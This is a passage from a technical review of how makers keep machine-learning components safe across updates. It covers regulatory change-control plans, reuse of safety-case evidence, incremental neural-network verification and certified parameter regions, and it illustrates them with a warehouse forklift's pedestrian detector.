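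A search in 2026 found no authorised device that learns without a release step. An FDA official confirmed at a webinar recorded in *Final Guidance* (2025) that the guidance applies to continuously learning devices, but nobody named one. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* reports that most radiology AI tools cleared by FDA run with fixed parameters. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that an authorised plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning. A device could learn without a release step and its public summary might not make this clear, but the known examples are closer to aviation's frozen models, except that permission to replace them comes faster.

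One example is Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to its locked model under a PCCP. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). The maker ensured that no patient's data appeared in more than one data set. Before installing the new version, it also checked that this version was no worse than the old one for subgroups of patients.

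### Few makers have used the plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, examined AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of the 794 devices, or 5.4%, had a PCCP, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers checked public reporting on each plan for a list of modifications, a modification protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users, and 72% of the plans had all four. An element missing from the public reporting may be in the confidential plan that FDA reviewed, but hospitals and outside researchers can't check.

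The count of 43 may be slightly low. Eglovitch reports that the first plan in the study dated from the third quarter of 2023, but FDA had authorised Caption Health's device with a plan that February. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, which used data up to April 2026, found that FDA's database and the individual device summaries did not match for 9 of 34 radiology devices with plans. A few missing plans would not change the conclusion that most makers do not have one.

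Use is growing, at least in radiology, where 22 of those 34 devices received clearance in 2025. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified. Some makers may not intend to retrain their models. A count of plans also doesn't measure how many updates makers have installed under them or whether those updates helped patients. Evidence on both would be a much better test of the scheme.

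### Rules in Europe, Japan and China

The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk AI systems in many industries. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's main requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in service, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications under Article 43(4).

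The Act therefore permits continued learning in principle, while EASA currently rules it out in flight. Article 15(4) of the Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs, as when a detector learns from its own mistaken labels. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

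*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must describe its future changes, and that its term "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in EU medical-device law. A provider could therefore write "periodic retraining to improve accuracy" and argue that it had planned every later version. FDA's requirement that a specific change be tied to a specific test leaves much less room for that argument. A proposed reform of EU medical-device law would introduce PCCPs in the EU too, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*.

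Japan has had a comparable scheme for medical devices, known as IDATEN, since 2020. Once the regulator confirms a maker's plan for improving a device, the maker can carry out the planned changes by notifying the regulator instead of seeking a new approval.

*Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that the Chinese regulator forbids adaptive learning in use. If a maker retrains a model on new data, the retrained model needs a new review only when its performance differs from that of the last registered version by a statistically significant amount. Otherwise, the maker handles the update through its own quality system.

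On its own, this threshold has a serious weakness, because a small test can miss a large difference. Suppose the old forklift detector misses 7 pedestrians in a test of 500 and the new one misses 15 in another test of 500. By the usual significance test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8.5% of the time, so the difference is not significant at the customary 5% level. Yet the new detector's measured detection rate is 97%, below the required 98%. Under FDA's approach, the maker has to show that the new version is good enough, so too little data counts against the maker.

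### What a plan can and cannot save

For the forklift, the benefit depends on how much of the assessment time is spent waiting for the outside assessor. If the assessor's review takes four of the six weeks and testing takes the other two, an authorised plan would let the maker install a new version every month with a delay of two weeks. In the fast-changing warehouse, where each month of age in the training data adds two misses a day, a detector that starts at seven misses a day would reach just under ten before the maker replaced it. That would keep it within its requirement, which is not possible with a six-week assessment.

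The main objection is that a plan only covers changes somebody foresaw. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate their changes when they apply. Makers can reduce the problem by planning for a type of change without knowing the details. The forklift's maker doesn't have to predict grey jackets if its plan covers clothing in general. But a broader plan needs broader tests, and a plan for "any change in the warehouse" would be too vague for the assessor to know what to test. Changes outside the plan still have to take the slow route, often when the maker most needs to act quickly.

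A plan also permits the maker to update the model but does not require it to. If the maker decides not to make a planned change, FDA does not treat that as a departure from the plan. In the radiology review, public summaries included neither continuous performance monitoring nor drift thresholds for retraining. If the full plans also lack these, a device could become steadily less accurate while its maker fully complied with the plan.

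Even for foreseen changes, the plan depends on a good acceptance test. If the forklift's test pictures include 5,000 pedestrians but only 20 who are kneeling, a new version can miss all 20 and still score 99%. The maker needs a separate pass mark for kneeling people and enough pictures of them to apply it. Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the maker tests 20 such versions on fresh pictures, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing the same pictures would make the test less independent. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this and leaves the answer to them.

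An assessor could check the acceptance tests before authorising the plan. The maker would deliberately produce some bad detectors, for example by removing kneeling people or night-time pictures from the training data, and run them through the agreed tests. If several passed, the assessor would know that the tests were too weak before anyone relied on them. Passing this check would be better evidence than a reviewer's opinion that the protocol looks thorough, though it would not prove that the tests catch every fault.

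### The pattern for a safety case

The top claim in this argument pattern is that every version installed under the plan is acceptably safe in the warehouse as described. Five narrower claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The plan covers this update. | A record of what the maker changed, matched to the authorised list | The new version also accepts images from an untested type of camera. |
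| The agreed tests reject unsafe versions. | The assessor's review of the pass marks and test data, and trials with deliberately bad detectors | A detector that misses kneeling people passes. |
| This version passed those tests. | Results on pictures the developers had not seen, compared with the original and latest versions | Test pictures leaked into training, or the maker kept trying until one version passed. |
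| The tests still represent the warehouse. | Recent pictures and checks for new clothing, lighting and layouts | Staff change into grey jackets after the maker collects the pictures. |
| The maker can find and withdraw a bad version. | Monitoring results and a rehearsed return to a suitable earlier version | Nobody detects the extra misses, or the earlier version no longer suits the warehouse. |

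The assessor settles the second claim when authorising the plan, but the maker must support the others again for each update, which can still take a lot of testing. FDA lets a maker propose fewer tests than it ran on the original device if it can justify leaving some out, and suggests citing earlier applications that used the same methods for similar changes. Such a precedent shows what a regulator once accepted, but to drop a test safely, the forklift's maker needs a reason to believe that this update did not change the behaviour the test checks.

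## Keep the parts of the safety case that the update did not affect

Retraining the forklift's detector does not change the truck's brakes or the labels on last year's pictures, so checking them again would waste time. Picardi and colleagues therefore propose transfer assurance, in which the maker keeps the parts of the safety case that an update does not affect and reassesses the others. They took the idea from transfer learning, which retrains only some of a network's layers.

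*Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the York group, presents an argument pattern that covers updates. The pattern includes a claim that the maker manages updates so that the model's contribution to the system's safety stays acceptable. The paper calls for evidence that an update introduces no hazardous errors, but leaves the method to future research. Transfer assurance provides a process, but only for offline retraining. The 2023 paper explains this process through examples and reports no experiment, so it does not measure how much work the process saves or how often engineers would keep evidence that they should have replaced.

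### Monitors for the assumptions

In the first stage, initial development, engineers apply AMLAS in full, then search the finished safety case for conditions that would undermine the argument if they changed. They design monitors for these conditions and write down what data each monitor needs, which sensor will supply it and what result should trigger a response. They also record why they chose each monitor, because whoever investigates an alarm will need to know which part of the safety case is in doubt.

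Sometimes the monitor follows from a context box. If engineers record in the safety case that a speech recogniser's training data consists of adult voices, the system needs a way to detect other voices. Models that use cameras are harder to monitor, because engineers can't easily detect a shift in something as complex as an image or check the model's answers during operation. Picardi and colleagues suggest using other information. A moisture sensor can detect when fog is too thick for a road-sign classifier to work reliably. A car has probably made a mistake if it detects a 30 mph sign on a British motorway, or if a pedestrian it has detected vanishes between two frames. Frequent emergency stops may also point to a fault before anyone gets hurt.

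Engineers can also check sensors against one another. In one example, a farm drone has a six-channel camera, and when channels 1, 3 and 4 give a certain result, channel 2 agrees 98% of the time. The engineers would expect about 20 disagreements in 1,000 such cases, so 60 would be a good reason to investigate. But this check would miss a new crop disease that caused the same error in every channel, because the channels would still agree.

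The paper also suggests monitoring how often a system encounters an object by counting the classifier's own predictions. This is risky for the forklift. With 500 pedestrians a day and a 98% detection rate, the daily count should be about 490. If detection fell to 90% while the warehouse became busier, 544 pedestrians would produce the same count. The monitor would show no change, although the truck would be failing to detect 54 people a day instead of ten. A separate count, perhaps from the warehouse doors, would avoid this.

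### From an alarm to an updated safety case

Change analysis, the second stage, begins when a monitor triggers a response or a developer wants to improve the model. Engineers work out which parts of the safety case the change affects and record their reasoning in a change impact report. Picardi and colleagues don't expect software to do this analysis, because it requires understanding both the monitor and the safety case.

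Instead of retraining, the engineers could, for example, keep the forklifts out of the aisles where people wear the new clothing and narrow the safety case to match. If they retrain, they plan the training and the new assurance work together, because the training method determines how much evidence they can keep.

Suppose the forklift's maker can either train a larger network from scratch or retrain the last layers of the existing one. The larger network might detect more pedestrians, but it would need a new training record and new tests of its speed on the truck's computer. If the developers chose it without consulting the safety engineers, they could add weeks to the assessment. Planning the update and its assessment together lets the maker account for that time before choosing, though it may tempt a maker in a hurry to pick the detector that is easiest to assure over the one that detects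 the most people.

In the third stage, redevelopment, the maker retrains the model and repeats only the affected parts of AMLAS. For example, if the maker adds a subclass of object, it has to justify how it collected and labelled the new data. Picardi and colleagues write that new assurance work on the historic data or the frozen parts of the model "may be unnecessary". The engineers then revise the monitors, because the new safety case may rest on different assumptions. The system then returns to service until the next trigger.

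The paper names an unsolved problem in each stage. In the first, conditions combine in too many ways for engineers to find all the combinations that matter. The stop-sign example from Paterson and colleagues has six conditions with three or four levels each, which already give 1,728 combinations. In change analysis, engineers have no guidance on when to gather new data, label subclasses or restrict the system's use. In redevelopment, where the process is supposed to save work, they have no strategy for partial assurance.

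### Finding the affected evidence

Engineers faced this problem before machine learning. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) says that developers traditionally review the evidence and the argument by hand after a change, and proposes software to highlight some of the change's effects. In *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima (2021) explain that ISO 26262 and UL 4600, which are used for road vehicles, divide maintenance into analysing the impact of the change and then updating the safety case.

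*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) proposes a way to automate part of the analysis. Engineers label the parts of the safety argument with semantic tags that describe what they are about, and express each piece of evidence as a measurement or a logical formula. After a change, they can query the argument tree to find the evidence that is no longer valid. The paper's example is the camera-based emergency braking system of a driverless factory vehicle.

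Some invented numbers show why such a vehicle would benefit from formulas. Suppose it can stop in time if

d ≥ v × t + v² / 2a,

where d is the distance at which the detector reliably finds a person, v is the vehicle's speed, t is its reaction time and a is its braking rate. At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 2 metres. A detection distance of 2.5 metres is enough. If the factory raises the speed to 2.5 metres per second, the vehicle needs 2.8 metres, and a query for everything tagged "speed" would lead straight to the failed claim. If an update instead adds a tenth of a second to the reaction time, the vehicle needs 2.2 metres and the inequality still holds, so nobody has to test the brakes again. If someone attaches a trailer, the formula itself may be wrong and the engineers must revise the argument.

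But the 2.5 metres is a test result for a particular detector, so engineers have to measure it again after retraining before they can use the formula. They should therefore include the model's parameters in the tags on every test of the detector's behaviour. A query after any retraining will then return all of those tests, which is correct but doesn't narrow the work much. If the engineers leave out the tag, the query will miss tests they need to repeat, and the safety case will look sound when it isn't.

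*Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) describes the most relevant tool for the forklift. The tool analyses how a change in a model's expected inputs affects the data sets and performance requirements, and recommends actions for the safety engineers. Carlan and colleagues demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector for automated driving. A similar tool could show that the forklift's data contains nobody in the new clothing, but it deals with whether the data is sufficient, so engineers would still need to test what the retrained detector does.

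### Rebuilding the argument automatically

Once engineers have new results, software can put them into the safety case. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. The robot slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops at a higher one.

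The engineers describe the robot in PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a mathematical model. They write a list of properties to check, such as the probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone. When they save this list, a plugin runs PRISM again and rebuilds part of the safety argument, with a claim for each property and the new result as its evidence. This avoids mistakes from copying results by hand.

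In the published model, the robot has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move and needs four moves to finish its patrol. The chance of entering one during a patrol is therefore at most 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. If new information raised the chance per move to 2%, this maximum would rise to 7.8%, and the next run would put the recalculated probability into the argument. A person would still have to decide whether it was acceptable, because this property specifies a probability to calculate but no acceptable limit.

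Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part of their framework used during design. In a planned later phase, engineers would classify each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain after a change, then decide which evidence to renew first according to its cost and its importance for safety. They leave learning components, which are a harder problem, to future work. Engineers can check a model of the rules that govern the robot's speed because they wrote those rules, but nobody wrote comparable rules for the forklift's detector. Software could insert the detector's new detection rate into the safety case, but somebody would have to measure it first.

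### New clothing for the forklift

Suppose the warehouse gives some of its staff lime-green high-visibility jackets, while the others keep their orange vests. The maker adds pictures of the new jackets to the old data and retrains only the last layers of the detector. The table shows what the engineers can do with the existing evidence.

| Evidence | Decision | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards and the 98% requirement | Keep | The truck, its task and the number of pedestrians are the same. |
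| Description of the warehouse | Replace | It does not mention lime jackets. |
| Labels on the old pictures | Keep | Nobody has changed the pictures or their labels. |
| Balance and coverage of the data | Recheck | The new pictures change the proportions of the whole collection. |
| Training record for the frozen layers | Keep | A digital fingerprint confirms that their parameters are identical. |
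| Reasons for choosing this network | Recheck | The frozen layers may not distinguish a lime jacket from lime packaging. |
| Training record for the last layers | Replace | These parameters are new. |
| Old test pictures | Keep and add to | They still show real conditions, provided the developers did not train on them, but they contain no lime jackets. |
| Old test results | Replace | They describe the old detector's behaviour. |
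| Speed on the truck's computer | Recheck | The network is the same size, so a short test should be enough. |
| Pattern of errors across frames | Replace | The new detector may make its mistakes in longer runs. |
| Alarm levels for the monitors | Recheck | The engineers set them from the old detector's outputs. |

The maker also needs some entirely new evidence, such as a check of the labels on the lime-jacket pictures. The maker avoids a lot of work on requirements and old data, but can't reuse any old results on how well the detector finds people.

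### Unchanged weights and changed behaviour

The main objection to transfer assurance is that freezing most of the network isn't enough to justify keeping any of those results. In a simple detector where only the last layer is retrained, the frozen layers turn each picture x into a list of features φ(x), and the last layer uses a list of weights w to compute the score w · φ(x). If retraining changes the weights by Δ, the score changes by Δ · φ(x). This is zero only when the changes happen to cancel out, so retraining on lime jackets can affect the score of every picture, including those of people in orange.

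Suppose the detector uses only two features, the amount of orange (o) and how much the outline resembles a standing person (u). It reports a pedestrian when the score is at least 2.5. The score is 3o + 2u before retraining and 2o + 3u afterwards.

| Person | o | u | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in orange | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.4, found | 4.6, found |
| Standing in lime | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.3, missed | 3.2, found |
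| Kneeling in orange | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.8, found | 2.2, missed |

The update works for lime jackets because it relies less on orange, which is also why it misses the worker kneeling in an orange vest. The frozen layers produce exactly the same features for this worker as before. With both weights set to 3, the model would have detected all three people, but freezing the earlier layers doesn't ensure that training reaches those weights. A list of unchanged parameters cannot rule out such effects, though experiments can measure how far they spread in real networks.

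### What reuse can still save

The best reply is to accept the objection and reuse only evidence that doesn't depend on the detector's behaviour. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) presents a safety-case template that connects a car's crash risk to the errors of its object detector. Its claims depend on the detector's task, so they stay the same when developers retrain the detector. Engineers run the retrained detector on the existing test data to measure its new error rates, then recalculate the higher-level risks automatically.

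This saves time because preparing the tests usually takes longer than running them. At ten pictures a second, a computer could test the forklift's detector on 5,000 pictures in under nine minutes. People need much longer to collect those pictures, label them and agree on what counts as a dangerous error. The maker can keep most of that work even if it discards every old test score.

The template still needs a correction for changes in the pattern of errors. In one worked example, a car approaching a stopped vehicle has up to 55 frames to detect it, and missing it in 14 or more could lead to a crash. Salay and colleagues calculate the risk by assuming that misses in different frames are independent, though they recognise that a reflective surface can cause repeated errors. With a miss rate of 10% per frame, the chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is about 0.08%. But if a detector misses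 the vehicle in every frame on 10% of approaches and in none on the rest, its miss rate per frame is the same and the chance of at least 14 misses is 10%, about 120 times as high. As with the forklift's majority vote, engineers need to check both the error rate and the assumption of independence for each new version.

An interface contract could include this check. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends documenting the conditions a learned component needs and the properties its outputs should have, and revising this contract as the model and its surroundings change. The forklift's contract could limit both how many people the detector misses overall and how often it misses the same person in several consecutive frames. If a new version met both limits, the engineers would have a good reason to keep their evidence about how the truck combines frames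 and applies its brakes. If it met only the overall limit, they would have to reassess that part of the truck.

Reusing parts of the safety case saves enough time only if the unavoidable tests are short enough. In the fast-changing warehouse, monthly releases are safe only if the assessment takes no more than half a month. Reuse could shorten the six-week assessment that much if most of the time is spent reviewing requirements and old data, but not if testing the new detector on a real truck takes three weeks by itself.

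### The pattern and how it can fail

The top claim of the resulting argument pattern is that the new version is acceptably safe in the warehouse as now described, based on listed evidence from earlier versions and listed new evidence. It needs support from six narrower claims:

1. The maker knows everything that changed. Fingerprints of the frozen layers, the data and the truck's other software can support this. The claim fails if, for example, a supplier updated the camera's software in the same week and nobody recorded it.

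2. The engineers have found all the evidence the change affects. They can combine a query over the tags with a review by people who know the truck. An untagged dependency would defeat this claim.

3. Every item they keep would remain true whatever the new detector's outputs were, or the new version meets a contract that protects it. Keeping the old calculation for the majority vote without checking for repeated errors would break this rule.

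4. The new version passes a complete set of tests of its behaviour, in both old and new conditions. This claim fails if a good overall score hides new misses among a small group, such as people who kneel.

5. The evidence they keep still fits what people have learned in service. Paterson and colleagues report that use of a prostate cancer diagnosis system revealed hazards that the designers had not identified, which led to a new review of the original hazard analysis. Engineers who carry such an analysis from version to version without looking at the incident reports could miss this.

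6. The maker can limit the harm if it has kept the wrong evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests a phased release because the full effect of a change to a learned component is hard to determine. If the maker first updates two of its twenty forklifts, they will meet about 1,000 people a day, and a drop in detection from 98% to 96% will add 20 misses a day instead of 200. This protection fails if nobody can detect the extra misses, or if trucks with different versions interfere with one another.

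The second and third claims depend most on human judgement, and a maker could test that judgement on its own past updates. For each update that went through a full reassessment, engineers who had not seen the results would mark the evidence they would have kept. The maker would count the updates in which the reassessment contradicted any of the marked evidence. Even if it found none in 20 updates, it could be 95% confident only that the true rate of such updates was below about 14%, assuming the 20 were independent and typical of later ones.

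## Prove that each update preserves the safety property

A mathematical proof can sometimes replace the engineers' judgement about what an update has affected. If they state a safety property precisely enough, a computer may be able to prove that the new version has it, or that every version that a restricted kind of training could produce will have it. The proof covers every input in a stated range, not just those somebody tested. But a property precise enough to prove may have little to do with whether the model can find people on a warehouse floor, and the restrictions on training may stop the model from learning much.

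### What a verified property is

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, define safety as the condition

f(x) ∈ D_out for every x ∈ D_in,

where f is the network, D_in is the set of inputs under consideration and D_out is the set of safe outputs. Suppose the forklift has a small learned speed controller as well as its pedestrian detector. A suitable property would be that the controller commands a speed of zero whenever a laser scanner reports an obstacle within two metres. Once a verifier has proved this, the engineers know that no permitted combination of load, floor slope and distance under two metres will make the controller drive on.

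In the simplest case, a model has two inputs between 0 and 1 and calculates

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b,

and safety requires y to be at most 1. With w₁ = 0.4, w₂ = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the output is largest when both inputs are 1, and it is then 0.8. This one calculation proves the property for infinitely many inputs.

A neural network is harder to verify because most of its units apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Verifiers often compute a lower and an upper limit for each unit's value, layer by layer. The true values always lie within these limits, but the limits can be far too wide, and this error tends to grow with the number of layers.

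### Reusing the old proof

Cheng and Yan save the limits that the original proof established for each layer. After an update, they look for the smallest part of the proof they need to repeat.

In one of their examples, two inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the original proof showed that the output is safe as long as a certain unit in the second layer stays at or below 12. Inputs seen in service then raise the upper limit of both ranges to 1.1. The quick method now gives that unit an upper limit of 12.4, because it doubles and adds the highest values of two earlier units, which calculate x₁ − 2x₂ and −2x₁ + x₂. Each can reach 3.1, but never for the same inputs, since one needs a high x₁ and the other a low one. An exact calculation over the first two layers gives a true maximum of 6.2, which is below the limit of 12. The rest of the old proof therefore still applies, and nobody has to verify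 the later layers again.

When the parameters change too, the engineers check each layer separately. They check that if a layer's inputs stay within the previous layer's old limits, its outputs stay within its own old limits. If every layer passes and the final outputs are safe, the new network has the safety property. These checks can run in parallel. If one layer fails, the engineers calculate wider limits for it and work out their effect on the following layers until the results fit within a later layer's old limits. In the worst case, they have to verify the whole network from scratch.

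Cheng and Yan tried this on a tenth-scale car that steers by camera. Its network takes a 224-by-224-pixel image and chooses the next point on the track to drive towards. Verification tools could not handle the whole network, so Cheng and Yan verified only the layers after the convolutional layers that extract image features. They set the input range from the lowest to the highest feature values in their data, plus a margin, and extended it when the car met values outside it. Across four cases, checking a wider input range took between 0.2% and 5% of the original verification time, and checking a fine-tuned network took between 4% and 38%. They froze the convolutional layers during fine-tuning, so the range of values reaching the remaining layers stayed the same, and the proof covered those layers directly.

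Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse a different part of the proof, namely the way the verifier divided the problem into cases. Their tool, IVAN, works as follows:

1. The verifier calculates a lower limit on the margin by which the original network satisfies the property. If the limit is negative and the verifier has found no real violation, it picks a ReLU unit and treats negative and non-negative inputs to that unit as separate cases. It keeps dividing until it has proved every case or found a counterexample.
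2. IVAN removes the divisions that hardly improved the limit.
3. It starts work on the updated network with the cases that remain.
4. If it can't prove one of them, it divides that case further, giving preference to units that were useful the first time.

In a small example from the paper, verifying the updated network from scratch takes nine of these calculations, and IVAN needs three.

IVAN still checks every remaining case on the new network, so a poor choice of cases can waste time but can't produce a false proof. This is a big advantage over transfer assurance, where a wrong judgement about what to keep leaves bad evidence in the safety case. If the new version lacks the property, the maker gets an input that shows the failure.

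Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks with between 300 and 9,508 units. The smallest networks advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and the others classify handwritten digits or small colour photographs. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for the image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the aircraft networks. In the best case, it cut verification time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a 43-fold speedup.

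Most of these updates only stored the parameters at lower precision, as a maker might when moving a model to a vehicle's computer. In a harder test, Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random. With changes of 2%, IVAN was still 1.3 to 2 times as fast as verifying from scratch, but with changes of 10% it was slower on four of the five networks. They argue that even the 2% change disturbs a network more than fine-tuning normally does. But they did not time IVAN on a network retrained with new data, so the forklift's maker would have to measure the benefit for monthly retraining.

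Neither method restricts training, so neither reduces accuracy. But the maker finds out whether the new version has the property only after training it, and may have to discard a month's work if it doesn't.

### Certifying a region of parameters

The maker can avoid that risk by doing the proof before the training. The verifier looks for a region T of possible parameter values such that

f_θ(x) ∈ D_out for every θ ∈ T and every x ∈ D_in,

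where θ stands for all the model's parameters together. Any update that ends inside T keeps the property, whatever data or training method produced it.

The two-input model shows how this works. Its highest output is 0.8 and the limit is 1. If each parameter may rise by r, the highest possible output is

(0.4 + r) + (0.3 + r) + (0.1 + r) = 0.8 + 3r,

which stays within the limit as long as r is at most 1/15, or about 0.067. The region is therefore a box in which w₁ lies between 0.333 and 0.467, w₂ between 0.233 and 0.367, and b between 0.033 and 0.167. If training proposes w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.1 with b unchanged, the software moves each weight to the nearest permitted value, 0.467 and 0.233. The proposed weights would have been safe too, since their highest output is also 0.8. A box is easy to check, but it excludes many harmless updates.

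The box is also valid only for the original input range. With the original parameters, inputs of 1.2 would give an output of 0.94, which is still safe. With the parameters at the top corner of the box, the same inputs would give 1.17, which is unsafe. The maker can use the margin of 0.2 for parameter changes or for wider inputs, but can't use all of it for both.

In principle, a certified region could cover online learning. The FAA objected that nobody can qualify each version of a model that changes after every flight. With a certified region, one proof covers all the versions in advance, provided that the software on each aircraft returns the parameters to the region after every training step. Twenty forklifts could then each learn something different and all keep the same property.

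### Finding the region and paying for it

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) gives each parameter a central value and a permitted distance from it. Together, these ranges define a box of permitted networks. The method first trains the central values as usual, then shrinks the distances until even the worst network in the box would classify enough of the training examples correctly. The box for each new task must lie inside the previous one. In one run, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task, and the researchers required the worst case to keep 95% of that. This guaranteed at least 90.5% accuracy on those training examples, however long training continued.

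They tested a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on handwritten digits, and AlexNet, a larger image classifier, on the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 photographs. After learning the photographs two classes at a time, AlexNet scored 73% when told which pair of classes to choose between and 19% when choosing among all ten. The same network trained on all the data at once scored 93% and 83%. Much of the ten-class gap probably comes from training without the old data, because methods that had the same restriction but gave no guarantees scored no more than 17% on that test. But the forklift's maker keeps its old pictures, so the fairer comparison is with the 83% from training on all the data.

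In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) try to find the largest possible box-shaped region. Their algorithm widens the box while adding a penalty if the worst-case accuracy inside it falls below the requirement, and a final calculation certifies the result. On a small digit classifier, finding the region took 13 seconds and brought total training time to 43 seconds, compared with about 16 seconds for ordinary training.

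The largest box isn't always the most useful, because it may leave room to change only parameters that don't help with the next task. In a two-task digit experiment, a network confined to an ordinary box reached 20% accuracy on the second task. When the researchers used a small sample of that task to decide which parameters to leave free, accuracy rose to 73%, though it varied a lot between runs. Without the sample, the best version of this technique reached 39%. So the method works much better if the maker has some idea of what the model will need to learn, which is also true of a predetermined change control plan. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest using certified regions to support such plans.

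*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. Its programs move around small grids and must avoid holes in the ice or poisoned apples. The engineers list every square where some move is forbidden, and the algorithm finds a box in which the program's most probable move on each of those squares is permitted. Suppose three of four moves are permitted on a square. If the program gives those three a combined probability above 3/4, at least one of them has more than 1/4 and the forbidden move has less than 1/4, so the most probable move is permitted.

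The researchers then moved the holes and retrained the programs for the new layout. When tested again on the original four-by-four grid, programs retrained without restrictions completed 10% of their trips safely. Programs retrained with a common method that discourages changes to important parameters but doesn't forbid them completed 60% safely. Programs retrained with the certified box completed 100% safely and learned the new layout as well as the others. On an eight-by-eight grid, the box slightly reduced performance on the new layout.

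The theorem of Anisimov and colleagues covers only the original layout, so it does not show that the program will avoid the new holes. Similarly, a region certified on people in orange vests would protect the forklift's ability to detect them, but the maker would still have to test the forklift on people in grey jackets.

### Are the regions large enough?

Twelve months of retraining may need to move the parameters further than one box allows, so the maker can calculate a new box around each accepted version. If the two-input model moves to w₁ = 0.45, w₂ = 0.25 and b = 0.05, its highest output falls to 0.75, and each parameter may then move by 1/12 instead of 1/15. When the property is a minimum accuracy, calculating a new box requires old examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that keeping some old examples substantially improved learning. Without them, each new box has to lie inside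 all the earlier ones, so the room for learning can only shrink.

A strict requirement leaves little room even at the start. Suppose the maker wants 95% confidence that every detector in the region finds at least 98% of pedestrians, and tests it on 5,000 randomly chosen ones. By the formula that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use, the worst error rate in the region, as measured on the test, must be no more than

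0.02 − √(ln 20 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0027,

or 13 misses. An exact binomial calculation is less cautious and allows 83. But a detector that already misses 80 of the 5,000 would then have a region in which even the worst version misses only three more. The pictures must also be a random sample of what the truck meets, separate from those used to choose the region. AMLAS verification data deliberately includes many hard cases, so the maker would need a second set.

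Network size also restricts these methods. In deep networks, the limits on each unit become so wide that the early layers can hardly change. AlexNet is the largest network in these studies with a certified range for every layer, and a limited search found nothing larger as of December 2026. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also worked with ResNet18, a deeper image network, and with the outputs of commercial language models, but in both cases they certified only a small classifier on top and left the rest fixed. With that approach, the forklift's model would have to adapt to grey jackets using only the features its frozen layers already extract.

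The maker could check whether this is enough on its own records. It would certify a region around last January's detector, confine each later update to that region, and compare how many pedestrians the updated detector misses with how many it misses after unrestricted retraining.

### Statistical guarantees for larger models

Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Retention-Centric Framework for Continual Learning with Guaranteed Model Developmental Safety*, gave up certainty to work with a much larger model. They updated CLIP ViT-B/16, an image-text matching model with about 150 million parameters. Their training method improves performance on a target class while requiring the average error on every protected class to be no higher than the old model's. If the error on a protected class rises during training, the algorithm gives that class more weight until its performance recovers.

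They used photographs taken from cars, and one of their aims was to recognise fog better without losing accuracy on five other kinds of weather. The old model recognised 40% of the foggy scenes. The table shows the results of five runs at each setting.

| Images per protected class | Runs with no loss on any protected class | Accuracy on fog |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 of 5 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 3 of 5 | 49% |
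| 2,000 | 5 of 5 | 43% |
| 4,000 | 5 of 5 | 43% |

Protecting the old abilities prevented most of the improvement. It limited the improvement much less for tunnels, where accuracy rose from 11% to 87% with 4,000 images per protected class, again with no losses in five runs. In another experiment, the method largely preserved performance on 364 kinds of scene while improving it on one more.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. Li and colleagues prove that if the new model does no worse on the protected training images, its true error can exceed the old model's only by a limited amount. One part of that amount is

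2√(ln(2m/δ) / 2n),

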